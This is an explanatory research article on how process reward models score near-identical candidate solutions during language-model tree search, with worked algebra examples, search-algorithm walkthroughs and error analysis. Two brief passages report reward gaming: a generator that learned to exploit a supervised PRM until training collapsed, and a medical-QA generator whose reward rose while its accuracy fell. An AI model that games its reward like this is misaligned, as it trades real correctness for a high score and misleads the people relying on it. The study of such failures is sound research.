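# Why process reward models struggle to separate near-identical candidate solutions in language-model tree search

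## Step scorers and how tree search uses their scores

A language model, called the generator, can solve a math problem by writing out its reasoning one step at a time and ending with an answer. Because it samples its text, repeated runs on the same problem give different solutions, some right and some wrong. A second model, called the scorer or verifier, rates these candidates. A system can use the scores to choose a finished solution or to guide the generator as it writes. Tree search guides the generator this way. The generator proposes several next steps, and the search uses their scores to decide which to build on.

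An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) expresses both scores as probabilities. The ORM estimates the probability that the final answer is correct given the whole chain of steps, and the PRM estimates the probability that step t is correct given the problem and the steps up to t. The paper traces ORMs to Uesato and colleagues (2022), and PRMs to both that work and Lightman and colleagues (2023), whose human-labelled dataset PRM800K remains a common training set. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that maps a text to a list of steps, each with a number, so an ORM is a PRM with a single step.

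Tree search compares prefixes, meaning solutions up to some step. Outcome reward models (ORMs) are bad at this because they are trained only on final outcomes, and Besta and colleagues note that they tend to score unfinished solutions too low. Process reward models (PRMs) are better suited to it, but they have difficulty when two prefixes are nearly identical and only one is right. If the two scores are close, the search may keep the wrong prefix.

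Solving 3(x − 2) = x + 8 shows how this can happen. Expanding the bracket gives 3x − 6 = x + 8, which simplifies to 2x − 6 = 8 and then x = 7. A generator that writes 3x + 6 instead of 3x − 6 in the first line, but makes no other mistake, gets x = 1.

### From a prefix to a number

Most PRMs are language models with a new last layer. An ordinary language model ends in a "head", a layer that turns the model's internal vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The builder of a PRM swaps in a head that outputs a judgement of correctness. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a typical design:

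1. Insert a special marker after every step of the solution.
2. Run the text through the model and take the internal vector at each marker. The model reads from left to right, so this vector depends only on the problem and the steps so far.
3. Pass the vector through a small two-layer network that outputs two numbers, or logits, one for "incorrect" and one for "correct".
4. Convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

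With two logits, the last operation is the same as applying the sigmoid function to their difference d, so the score is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 2.20 gives a score of 0.90, and a difference of 1.99 gives 0.88.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, read the score at the last token of each step. *TrajSelector* (2025) saves computation by feeding the scorer the generator's internal vectors. To find errors, users compare the score with a threshold, usually 0.5 according to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025). Best-of-N and beam search only rank candidates, so they don't need a threshold.

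A PRM processes each candidate separately. Gadetsky and colleagues also do this at test time, although they train their model on batches of solutions. The score gap between near-identical candidates such as 3x − 6 and 3x + 6 is therefore the difference between two independent computations, each made without access to the other line. Pairwise comparison models are the exception because they take two candidates as one input.

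### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.9 on a step can mean either 90 percent confidence that the step is correct or that nine out of ten continuations from it will reach a correct answer. Gadetsky and colleagues note that researchers define process reward models (PRMs) in both ways, and adopt the first definition. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for the first kind of model and call the second a value model. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) uses the second meaning, defining a step's value as the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer. The meaning of a trained scorer's output depends largely on its training labels. Human annotators judge the step itself, whereas Monte Carlo labels measure how often sampled continuations from that step succeed.

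The two meanings give different scores for the flipped sign. Suppose the generator writes 3x + 6 = x + 8, and in six out of ten continuations it rechecks the multiplication and restores the minus. The step is wrong, so its score should be near 0 under the first meaning, but 0.6 under the second. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates this case, where a wrong step gets a high reward because the generator later corrects it, and the reverse, where a correct step gets a low reward because the generator fails afterwards.

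The second meaning also ties the score to one generator. A stronger generator recovers from more mistakes, so the same prefix has a higher value even though its correctness doesn't change. A scorer trained on one generator's continuations may therefore be inaccurate for another's. This is part of why *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining a process reward among the drawbacks of process reward models.

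### Three near-identical pairs

Near-identical candidates are candidate solutions to the same problem that are close in text or meaning by a stated measure, though they may differ in correctness. The algebra problem has three such pairs, and the right score gap differs for each.

| Pair | First candidate | Second candidate | Gap wanted if the score means "this step is correct" | Gap wanted if it means "a correct answer is likely from here" |
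|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step, reworded | Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = x + 8 | Multiplying out the left side gives 3x − 6 = x + 8 | None | Almost none |
| One flipped sign | Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = x + 8 | Expand the bracket: 3x + 6 = x + 8 | Close to 1 | Large, reduced by however often the generator repairs the error |
| Two valid steps | Subtract x from both sides: 2x − 6 = 8 | Subtract 3x from both sides: −6 = −2x + 8 | None | The difference in success rates |

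The wrong expansion is one character edit away from the right one, and the harmless rewording is many edits away, but only the wrong expansion changes the mathematics. A scorer that responded to the amount of changed text would therefore give the right and wrong expansions nearly the same score, and give the right expansion and its rewording different scores.

In the third pair, both steps are valid, but the second leaves a negative coefficient, which gives the generator another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the generator reaches the correct answer 95% of the time from the first step and 80% from the second. A scorer that estimates future success should score the steps 0.15 apart, while one that estimates step correctness should score them the same. So to tell whether close scores on similar candidates indicate a fault, we need to know which kind of pair the candidates form and what the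 scorer was meant to estimate.

### One score for a whole chain

To rank complete solutions, a search has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. The common rules take the last score, the lowest score, the product of all scores or their mean. The table applies these rules to invented step scores for the two solutions of the algebra problem.

| Rule | Right solution, x = 7 (0.90, 0.92, 0.95) | Wrong solution, x = 1 (0.88, 0.94, 0.96) | Solution chosen |
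|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | 0.96 | Wrong |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.88 | Right |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.794 | Wrong |
| Mean | 0.923 | 0.927 | Wrong |

The scorer gives the correct first step a slightly higher score. Three of the four rules don't preserve this ordering, because the later steps of the wrong solution score slightly higher. Such scores are plausible because each line after the sign error follows correctly from the one before it. Training does little to prevent this, since labels usually stop at the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* explains that they stop there because the correctness of anything after an error is hard to define.

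The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given correct steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. If each score is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, it already covers the earlier steps and the risks still ahead, so multiplying the scores counts the same risks several times. This favors using the last score alone, since it is based on the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this argument and found that the last score worked clearly better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a judging language model. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Gadetsky and colleagues train for step correctness and still found the last score marginally better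 than the product.

One argument for using the minimum is that a single false step breaks a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts it on this "weakest link" principle, although the mean did slightly better in its tests. The mean has the known weakness that good steps dilute a bad one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) shows this in medical question answering, with a PRM as the training reward. Under the mean, the generator's reward climbed towards 1.0 while its accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's, whereas accuracy improved under the minimum. Current practice remains mixed, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in using the product for PRMs trained as classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued outputs.

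*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared two rules for combining step scores, holding the solutions and the step scores fixed. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen family and 32 solutions per problem, it tested the product against the geometric mean, which removes the product's penalty on solutions with many steps. The two rules chose different solutions on 121 of 500 school-level word problems (GSM8K) and on 216 of 500 harder competition problems (MATH-500). Yet accuracy barely changed, with 447 correct answers under both rules on GSM8K and 372 against 369 on MATH-500. In most of these disagreements both chosen solutions had the correct answer, so the number of changed selections is a poor measure of lost accuracy.

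### Three searches on one tree

The tree below extends the algebra example. All scores are invented, and every line under the flipped sign inherits the error.

```
3(x − 2) = x + 8
├─ 3x − 6 = x + 8              0.90
│   ├─ 2x − 6 = 8              0.92 ── x = 7   0.95
│   └─ −6 = −2x + 8            0.83 ── x = 7   0.93
├─ 3x + 6 = x + 8  (wrong)     0.88
│   ├─ 2x + 6 = 8              0.94 ── x = 1   0.96
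│   └─ 6 = −2x + 8             0.81 ── x = 1   0.90
└─ 3x − 6 = x + 8  (reworded)  0.84
```

**Best-of-N** samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Here the candidates are the four finished branches, and the scores are used only once, at the end. Scoring by the minimum selects x = 7, and scoring by the product selects x = 1. The correct solutions remain in the pool until then, so oracle selection, which takes a correct candidate whenever one exists, would succeed. Gadetsky and colleagues used ten PRMs to select among eight solutions per problem on three mathematics benchmarks. All ten averaged between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for oracle selection.

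Weighted voting makes the final answer depend less on the single highest-scoring solution. In the version that *SCAN* (2025) calls Min-Vote, each solution adds its lowest step score to the total for its answer. In the tree, x = 7 gets 0.90 + 0.83 = 1.73 and x = 1 gets 0.88 + 0.81 = 1.69. Several similar correct solutions can therefore outweigh a single wrong solution that has a slightly higher score.

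At each step, **beam search** keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes and extends them. Suppose it keeps two and ranks them by their newest step score. At the first cut, it keeps 3x − 6 (0.90) and the wrong 3x + 6 (0.88), and drops the reworded correct line (0.84). Rewording lowered the score by 0.06, three times as much as flipping the sign did. At the second cut, it keeps 2x + 6 = 8 (0.94) and 2x − 6 = 8 (0.92), and drops the other two lines. The final scores are 0.96 and 0.95, and the search returns the wrong answer, x = 1.

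With a width of one, the search would have returned x = 7, but only by a margin of 0.02 at the first step. If the wrong expansion had scored 0.91, the search would have discarded both correct lines immediately, and no later score could have restored them. This is the main difference from best-of-N, where a poor score on an early step can still matter less by the end.

*GPRM* (2026) tests a greedy search with lookahead. At each step, the generator writes eight complete solutions from the current prefix, and the PRM scores each candidate step together with the text that follows it. The search then commits to a step that the PRM has judged correct. The extra text gives the PRM more information, but the generator has to write eight full solutions for every step. Gadetsky and colleagues instead ran several independent beam searches to keep the candidates diverse. This beat best-of-N by 2.8 points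 with a one-billion-parameter generator but did worse with larger ones.

**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) spreads its effort over the tree instead of cutting branches. It repeats four phases, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out. Selection walks down the tree to a promising node. Expansion has the generator add new steps there. Simulation continues to an answer to estimate what the node is worth, and backpropagation updates the estimates along the path. At each node s, selection takes the step a with the highest value of

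Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q is the running estimate of the step's value, N(s) counts visits to the node, N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken that step, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term favours steps that the search has tried less often.

For example, the correct expansion and the one with the flipped sign might be the only two children, with Q at 0.90 and 0.88, c = 1, and ten visits split six to four. The correct branch then scores 0.90 + 0.62 = 1.52 and the wrong one scores 0.88 + 0.76 = 1.64, so the search visits the wrong one next. A gap of 0.02 in Q is too small to outweigh a difference of two visits, so the search splits its visits almost evenly between the two branches while the estimates stay this close. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 simulations and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical settings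 for mathematics. If the near-tie occurs at the first step, the wrong branch can take up half of those simulations.

Many language-model versions of MCTS replace the simulation with a learned scorer. In the implementation by Besta and colleagues, a value model supplies the starting estimate for each new node, and the search returns the path whose final step has the highest estimated value. The scorer therefore affects both which branches the search explores and which path it returns. The wrong branch remains a candidate without having to survive pruning, and at the end the search again picks it because its score of 0.96 is higher than the correct branch's 0.95.

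### Present uses

Reranking and search remain standard uses of PRMs, including with newer reasoning models. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) sampled 64 solutions per problem from a four-billion-parameter reasoning model and weighted the votes with a PRM. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy from 86.7 to 87.5 percent on the AIME 2025 contest problems and from 65.0 to 67.5 percent on the HMMT 2025 problems. Outside mathematics, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies PRMs to agents that analyse data, where a step includes an action and its output. It lists best-of-N, beam search and reinforcement learning as uses for the scores.

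A scoring error lasts longer in reinforcement learning than in search, because a training reward changes the generator's parameters while a search score affects only one problem. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on the rewards of a conventional supervised PRM alone, the generator learned to exploit the scorer and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The same generator completed its training with their unsupervised PRM, although the two scorers had done about equally well at choosing among eight finished solutions.

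## What search runs show when candidates are almost the same

In *BPP-Search*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model (PRM) and used it to guide a tree search. Among the candidates that remained at the end, they found some correct and incorrect ones that differed only subtly and received comparable scores from the PRM.

### The task and the tree

The task comes from operations research, which uses optimisation to plan deliveries, schedules and stock. The generator reads a word problem and writes a mathematical model of it, and a solver then computes the best value. In one problem, a farm in Nebraska needs 13 units of nitrogen at the lowest cost and can buy four fertilizers. The cheapest source costs $17 for 4 units, so the right answer is $55.25. The model must include a constraint that the farm buys at least 13 units. If the generator changed one symbol and wrote "at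 most 13", the cheapest plan would be to buy nothing, and the answer would be $0.

The search tree has four layers:

1. The question.
2. The sets and parameters, here the list of fertilizers with their prices and nitrogen content.
3. The variables, here the amount of each fertilizer to buy.
4. The objective and the constraints.

Each node has at most three children, so a full tree takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls to the generator and ends in 27 complete models. Beam search takes 15 calls and ends with six complete models at a width of 2, or 21 calls and nine models at a width of 3. Constraints appear only in the last layer, so two models that differ in one inequality sign can be identical up to that layer, and there is no later step that could expose the mistake.

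Wang, Yu and colleagues built their PRM by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model as a classifier. It takes a partial or complete optimisation model as input, and its probability for "correct" is the score. They made incorrect training examples with very small edits, such as flipping inequality signs, swapping indices, deleting constraints and turning minimisation into maximisation. They made extra correct examples by swapping the two sides of an inequality and adjusting the sign, which changes the text but not the mathematics. The close scores therefore can't be due to a complete lack of such examples in training. However, the edits followed fixed rules, and the generator's own mistakes may look different.

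### What the inspection leaves open

The evidence for close scores comes from a manual inspection of final beams. The paper describes mixed, highly similar candidates as appearing "frequently" in one passage and "sometimes" in another. It gives no count of such beams, no measure of similarity and no score gaps. The paper calls the scores "comparable", which could mean a gap of 0.001 or 0.1, and it isn't clear how often the wrong candidate scored higher. The researchers blame their use of the PRM, which they trained to classify but relied on for fine-grained scores.

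The PRM was 98.2% accurate on its own test set, but a scorer that accurate can still rank final candidates badly. Accuracy only measures whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, and two near-identical models can both score above 0.5 when only one is right. The PRM's dataset also contains models with the wrong data or a broken format, which are probably easy to reject. By the last layer, the search has already dropped the prefixes that the PRM scored low, so the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

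### Beam width and pairwise reranking

Wang, Yu and colleagues support their explanation with two results. Widening the beam sometimes lowered accuracy, and a pairwise comparison model often chose better than the PRM in the last layer. The comparison model starts from the same Qwen base and estimates the probability that the first of two complete candidate models is better. Each candidate's final score is its average over comparisons with all the others.

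GPT-4o was the generator throughout. The table shows accuracy on three datasets. The numbers in brackets are counts of solved problems, calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | StructuredOR, 30 problems | NL4OPT, 143 problems | Mamo-ComplexLP, 72 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.733 (22) | 0.699 (100) | 0.555 (40) |
| Random greedy search | 0.833 (25) | 0.692 (99) | 0.513 (37) |
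| Beam search, width 2 | 0.800 (24) | 0.783 (112) | 0.652 (47) |
| Beam search, width 3 | 0.766 (23) | 0.755 (108) | 0.666 (48) |
| Pairwise reranking, width 2 | 0.933 (28) | 0.804 (115) | 0.652 (47) |
| Pairwise reranking, width 3 | 0.866 (26) | 0.797 (114) | 0.722 (52) |

A wider beam gives the PRM more complete models to choose from, including more wrong ones that might outscore a right one. But going from width 2 to width 3 lost only one problem on StructuredOR and four on NL4OPT, and gained one on Mamo-ComplexLP. Even if NL4OPT had four losses and no gains, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so these results alone don't establish that wider beams do worse.

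The evidence for reranking is stronger, although it too rests on small numbers. At width 2, reranking solved four more problems than the PRM alone on StructuredOR, three more on NL4OPT and the same number on Mamo-ComplexLP. At width 3, it solved 13 more across the three datasets, with a gain on each. A net gain of 13 is unlikely to be due to chance, unless there were nearly forty or more problems that only one of the two methods solved. Widening the beam from 2 to 3 raised the total slightly with reranking, from 190 to 192, but lowered it with the PRM alone, from 183 to 179.

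These gains suggest that the PRM was choosing badly in the last layer, but they don't show that similarity was the reason. The comparison model differs from the PRM in its training data as well as its input, since it learned from correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. A scorer trained on the same solutions but reading them one at a time might have made some of the same gains. The paper also doesn't report whether reranking helped most on beams with near-identical candidates. The comparison model's test accuracy of 75.6% isn't comparable with the PRM's 98.2%, because the comparison model was tested only on picking the correct solution from a pair.

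The choice of problems also affects the accuracies. Wang, Yu and colleagues kept only problems for which GPT-4o had produced at least one correct model in a full tree, which left 30 of 38 problems on StructuredOR, 143 of 289 on NL4OPT and 72 of 211 on Mamo-ComplexLP. This filter is useful for studying selection because it removes problems the generator couldn't solve, but it also makes the accuracies much higher than they would be on the full test sets. If the excluded problems count as failures, the best reranking results fall to 74%, 40% and 25%.

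For both beam search and reranking, the paper's headline table reports results at the better beam width for each dataset, which is 2 for StructuredOR and NL4OPT and 3 for Mamo-ComplexLP, so no single width gives all three results. These tests count a candidate as correct if it reaches the right objective value. A candidate that leaves out a constraint can still reach that value, and so count as correct, if the constraint doesn't affect the optimum.

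### A test with random choices

Greedy search takes the highest-scored candidate at each layer. Random greedy search instead picks at random from the candidates whose scores are within a set margin of the highest. If the order of close scores were informative, ignoring it should lower accuracy, but greedy search solved 162 of the 245 problems and random greedy search solved 161.

This fits the view that small differences in the PRM's scores contained little information about correctness. The evidence is weak because the paper doesn't give the margin or how often more than one candidate fell within it. The result also covers all candidates with close scores, not only those with similar text. Larger score differences were clearly useful, since picking a random leaf of the full tree solved only 143 of the same problems, while beam search with a width of 2 solved 183.

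### Where near-identical candidates come from

Tree search produces similar candidates because it samples several next steps from the same prefix, and the most likely next steps are often different wordings of one idea. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*. They sampled between two and ten next steps from each of 1,000 prefixes in GSM8K search trees, then grouped the steps by their embeddings, vectors that a model computes to represent text. The average number of steps per group rose linearly with the number of samples, so most extra samples fell into groups that already existed.

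Selection can make the surviving candidates even more alike, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call "path homogenization" in *Stepwise Reasoning Checkpoint Analysis*. A search that keeps only high-scoring steps tends to keep steps with similar approaches, and any bias in the PRM adds to the effect. Rejected candidates can also contain much of the same reasoning as chosen ones. *ChainPrune* (2026) finds equivalent steps in both, often at similar positions. These shared steps don't help a scorer tell the candidates apart.

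The reduction in generated text from removing equivalent steps gives a rough idea of how common those steps are. In *EquivPruner*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise equivalent next steps and kept one from each group. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen generator and Monte Carlo tree search, this reduced generated text by 48% on GSM8K and 31% on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96.44% to 96.59% on GSM8K and from 83.4% to 84.0% on MATH. The reduction doesn't equal the share of duplicate steps, because removing a step also removes everything the search would have built on it. *Chopping Trees* (2025) similarly merges equivalent steps before the search adds them to its list of prefixes to explore.

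In beam search, duplicates also take up places that different candidates could use, though this seems to lower accuracy only slightly. When Liu and colleagues removed equivalent steps from a beam of three, accuracy rose from 82.0 to 82.2 percent on MATH, from 96.06 to 96.13 percent on GSM8K and from 10.0 to 13.3 percent on AIME 2024. Each gain amounts to one more problem solved. The benefit was larger when the search also looked ahead before choosing, with accuracy on MATH rising from 80.8 to 82.6 percent. These figures are for steps that really are equivalent. When near-identical steps differ in correctness, merging them can discard the correct one.

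### How similar the continuations are

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured the similarity of continuations throughout the search trees of a pilot study. They ran beam search on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM as the scorer. The beam held 20 prefixes with 20 children each, so the PRM had up to 400 candidates to score at each step. For each prefix, the researchers collected the continuations that led from it to a final answer. They left out the shared prefix, embedded each continuation with a separate text encoder, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

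Most of the continuations had a similarity above 0.95. The researchers found similar redundancy with Monte Carlo tree search and with the larger Qwen3-32B as the generator. They also found it on StrategyQA, a set of general reasoning questions, where they used the generator's own confidence instead of a PRM to guide the search.

More similar continuations also tended to give fewer distinct answers. The average rank correlation between similarity and the number of distinct answers was close to −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, so similarity is only a rough guide to how many answers a group will contain. The number of answers is also a poor guide to correctness, because twenty continuations that repeat the same mistake can be as similar as twenty correct ones and will also give a single answer.

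### Why similar embeddings can hide different mathematics

Two continuations with a similarity of 0.95 aren't necessarily duplicates. Because they solve the same problem, use the same names and numbers, and come from the same generator, a general text encoder may rate them as close even if their reasoning differs. The pilot study doesn't include the baseline needed to interpret the figure, such as the similarity between solutions that use different methods.

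Wang, Song and colleagues compared embedding similarity with human judgment. Annotators marked whether the two steps in each pair were the same, for 200 pairs from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. Similarity scores from SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence encoder, correlated only weakly to moderately with these judgments, at 0.46 on GSM8K and 0.41 on MATH. The researchers note that SimCSE often ignores changes in numbers. Fine-tuning it on pairs of reasoning steps raised the correlations to 0.88 and 0.66. Huang and colleagues used a different and much larger encoder, so these figures may not apply to their study, but an encoder still needs checking before we treat its similarity scores as a measure of equivalence.

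Edit distance, which counts character changes, isn't a reliable substitute, since its correlation with the same human judgments was 0.31 on GSM8K and 0.50 on MATH. Liu and colleagues describe two steps that share almost all their words. Both find a critical point at u = 2 and prepare to evaluate a function there, but one also evaluates it at the boundary u = √3. If the best value lies on the boundary, only the step that includes it will lead to the right answer.

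Treating such steps as equivalent can lower accuracy, depending on the generator and the encoder. Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral generator. When they used general sentence embeddings to decide which steps to remove, accuracy fell from 36.6 to 33.0 percent. Using their own classifier, trained on mathematical steps, instead raised accuracy from 36.6 to 37.4 percent. With the stronger Qwen generator, the same general embeddings lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, and embeddings from a model specialised in mathematics raised it by 0.4 points.

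The mathematical analysis by Huang and colleagues has the same weakness. It assumes that steps with close embeddings lead to similar outcomes. They apply it mainly to uncertainty about the generator's final answer, but it also works for the chance of reaching the correct answer. In that version, the chances of success after two steps can differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings, where L is a constant. To estimate the average chance of success to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take n samples, where

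n ≥ ( 2 · min(L²U, 1/4) / ε² + 2/(3ε) ) · ln(2/δ).

U measures how spread out the embeddings of the possible next steps are. It equals one minus the average cosine similarity between two independently sampled steps. When U is small, the formula can require far fewer samples.

The algebra problem shows where this fails. Suppose the generator writes 3x − 6 half the time and 3x + 6 the other half, and the two steps have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Then U is 0.005, and with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the formula requires 29 samples. Now suppose the chance of success is 0.95 after the correct step and 0.05 after the wrong one. The embeddings are only 0.14 apart, so L must be at least 6.4. This raises the requirement to about 174 samples, close to the maximum of about 209 for any set of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when steps differ in a single digit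 or sign. Their analysis also doesn't limit the chance of discarding a correct branch.

A search can avoid some of these problems by comparing the answers that candidates lead to. Wang, Zeng and colleagues pause the search after each step, add "So the answer is" to every prefix, and group the prefixes by the answer the generator gives. The search then takes the highest-scored prefix from each group in turn. In the algebra problem, the correct expansion and its rewording would ideally both give 7, while the expansion with the flipped sign would give 1. A beam of two would then keep one prefix for each answer, however close the scores were.

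With a one-billion-parameter Llama generator and a seven-billion-parameter PRM, the full method raised accuracy from beam search's 63.2 percent to 65.2 percent on MATH-500, and from 26.8 to 39.7 percent on AIME problems. Part of this gain comes from adding the intermediate answers to the final pool of candidates. Grouping candidates by answer works poorly when the generator can't yet give a sensible answer. In a worked example from the paper, the answers after the first two steps were wrong or incomplete.

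### Spending less on similar steps

Huang and colleagues use similarity to decide how much of the tree to explore. When the similarity among the next steps from a prefix exceeds a relative threshold, the search keeps only the few highest-scoring steps and generates fewer children from each. Otherwise, it keeps all the candidates and generates the usual number of children.

The PRM's scores still decide which of the similar steps survive, so the rule relies on the PRM to rank a correct step above a near-identical wrong one when they compete for the last place. In the main experiments, the search using this rule kept two candidates and generated two children from each, while the ordinary search used four.

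With Llama-3.1-8B and a PRM, the rule reduced the amount of text beam search generated on GSM8K by 22%. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0% on GSM8K, from 59.3% to 58.0% on MATH-500, and from 8.9% to 6.7% on AIME 2024. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose on GSM8K and AIME 2024 and fell by 0.3 points on MATH-500. The losses could mean that the PRM sometimes dropped a correct step in favour of a similar wrong one. They could also come from the final vote, which picks the most common answer among the remaining solutions, because the rule can change how many solutions remain.

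## The mathematics of small score gaps and noisy scores

A search keeps the worse of two candidates when the errors in their scores outweigh the average gap the PRM gives such candidates. Near-identical candidates tend to have a small average gap, which makes a wrong ranking more likely. But their errors also tend to be similar, which makes a wrong ranking less likely because similar errors cancel when we subtract one score from the other.

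### The chance of ranking a pair wrongly

Suppose the PRM scores the right candidate m₁ + e₁ and the wrong candidate m₂ + e₂, where m₁ and m₂ are its average scores for such candidates and e₁ and e₂ are errors with mean zero. We assume that the expected gap, D = m₁ − m₂, is positive. The errors are normally distributed, each with standard deviation s, and their correlation is r. They are independent when r = 0 and equal when r = 1.

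The wrong candidate scores higher when e₂ − e₁ is greater than D. The variance of e₂ − e₁ is s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r), so

P(wrong order) = Φ( −D / (s · √(2(1 − r))) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table works three cases with s = 0.1.

| Expected gap D | Correlation r | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
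| 0.10 | 0 | 0.141 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 41% |

Raising the correlation to 0.9 while keeping the gap at 0.10 almost removes the risk of misranking. If a PRM overrates neat formatting by 0.2, for example, two equally neat candidates both gain 0.2 and their order doesn't change. But if the gap also shrinks to 0.01, the ranking is close to a coin toss, because the gap is ten times smaller than in the first row while its standard deviation is only about three times smaller. The correlation would have to reach 0.99 to bring the risk back down to 24%. Similarity therefore makes misranking more likely when it shrinks D faster than it shrinks √(1 − r).

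Near-identical candidates can have a large D. For the flipped sign, a good scorer of step correctness would give a D close to 1, and the shared error would then make the pair easy to rank. When both steps are valid, D may rightly be small, and ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

A PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that reward noise is a learned function of the prompt and the response, even when the analysis treats it as random. The 24% is therefore a frequency over many pairs of the same kind, and scoring one pair repeatedly and averaging the results won't reduce it. The formula depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the gap, so we can apply it without knowing s or r separately. If the gaps over a set of labelled pairs average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives a 31%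 chance of a wrong order. Counting the wrong orders directly is safer where labels exist, because the errors may not follow a bell curve.

Normally distributed errors can be any size, so some risk always remains. *Discretizing Reward Models* also considers bounded errors, where the score rises by a fixed amount for each level of quality. If every error is smaller than half that amount, the scorer never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it can still give equally good responses different scores. If the errors are spread evenly over the permitted range, two equally good responses score more than a tenth of a quality level apart in 81% of cases. A scorer could therefore give the correct expansion and its rewording visibly different scores and still rank every wrong line below both.

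### Smoothness and the flipped sign

If a PRM's internal vectors for two texts are almost the same, the scores must be almost the same too, whatever the mathematics says. The standard way to express this is a Lipschitz bound,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖,

where u and v are the two vectors, ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them, f is the scoring function and L is a constant that limits how steeply the score can change. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) notes that reward models built from standard network parts satisfy such a bound on any bounded set of inputs.

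*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the error this causes. The derivation is for one feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that processes each position separately, but it applies equally to a scoring head. Suppose the two vectors are δ apart and the desired outputs are C apart. The actual outputs can differ by at most Lδ, so at least one must miss its target by at least (C − Lδ)/2. In the flipped-sign example, the desired scores are 1 and 0, so C = 1. With δ = 0.1 and L = 4, the scores can be at most 0.4 apart, and at least one is off by 0.3 or more. Getting both right would require an L of at least 10. Training could produce a function this steep, but it would also magnify small, harmless differences such as a change of wording.

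The bound matters only if the vectors are close. Jaiswal and colleagues measured the distances in a one-billion-parameter language model, using template sentences that differed in a single word or number, such as "their" and "there", the years 1847 and 1851, or two painkillers. The distances stayed near zero through most of the layers and grew only in the last few. For numbers they stayed small even in the final layer, which suggests that a model scoring arithmetic may have trouble separating solutions that differ by one number.

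The researchers argue that once the middle layers erase a distinction, later layers can't recover it. But their own measurements suggest that the distinction often survives, since for most pairs the distance grows again near the end of the network. Each layer also rescales its input before the feed-forward part uses it, so a small raw distance may not be small after rescaling. They measured an ordinary language model, and training it to judge steps could increase the distance between such pairs.

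In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about a sequence and a copy that repeats its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. A low-precision number format can then round the difference away, which makes the two texts impossible for the model to tell apart. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last symbol of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string was about 300 symbols long. It did better when given a hint to check carefully, and when the string alternated between ones and zeros. The proof doesn't cover the algebra pair, because a flipped sign isn't a repeated token and written mathematics is much more varied than a run of ones.

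Training may also favour scorers that react too little to small changes. Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input occupy isolated points among the possible parameter settings. Training is therefore more likely to produce a function whose output stays the same under most small edits to the input. Their standard hard case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, where changing any digit changes the answer. Similarly, changing almost any sign or number in a correct solution makes it wrong.

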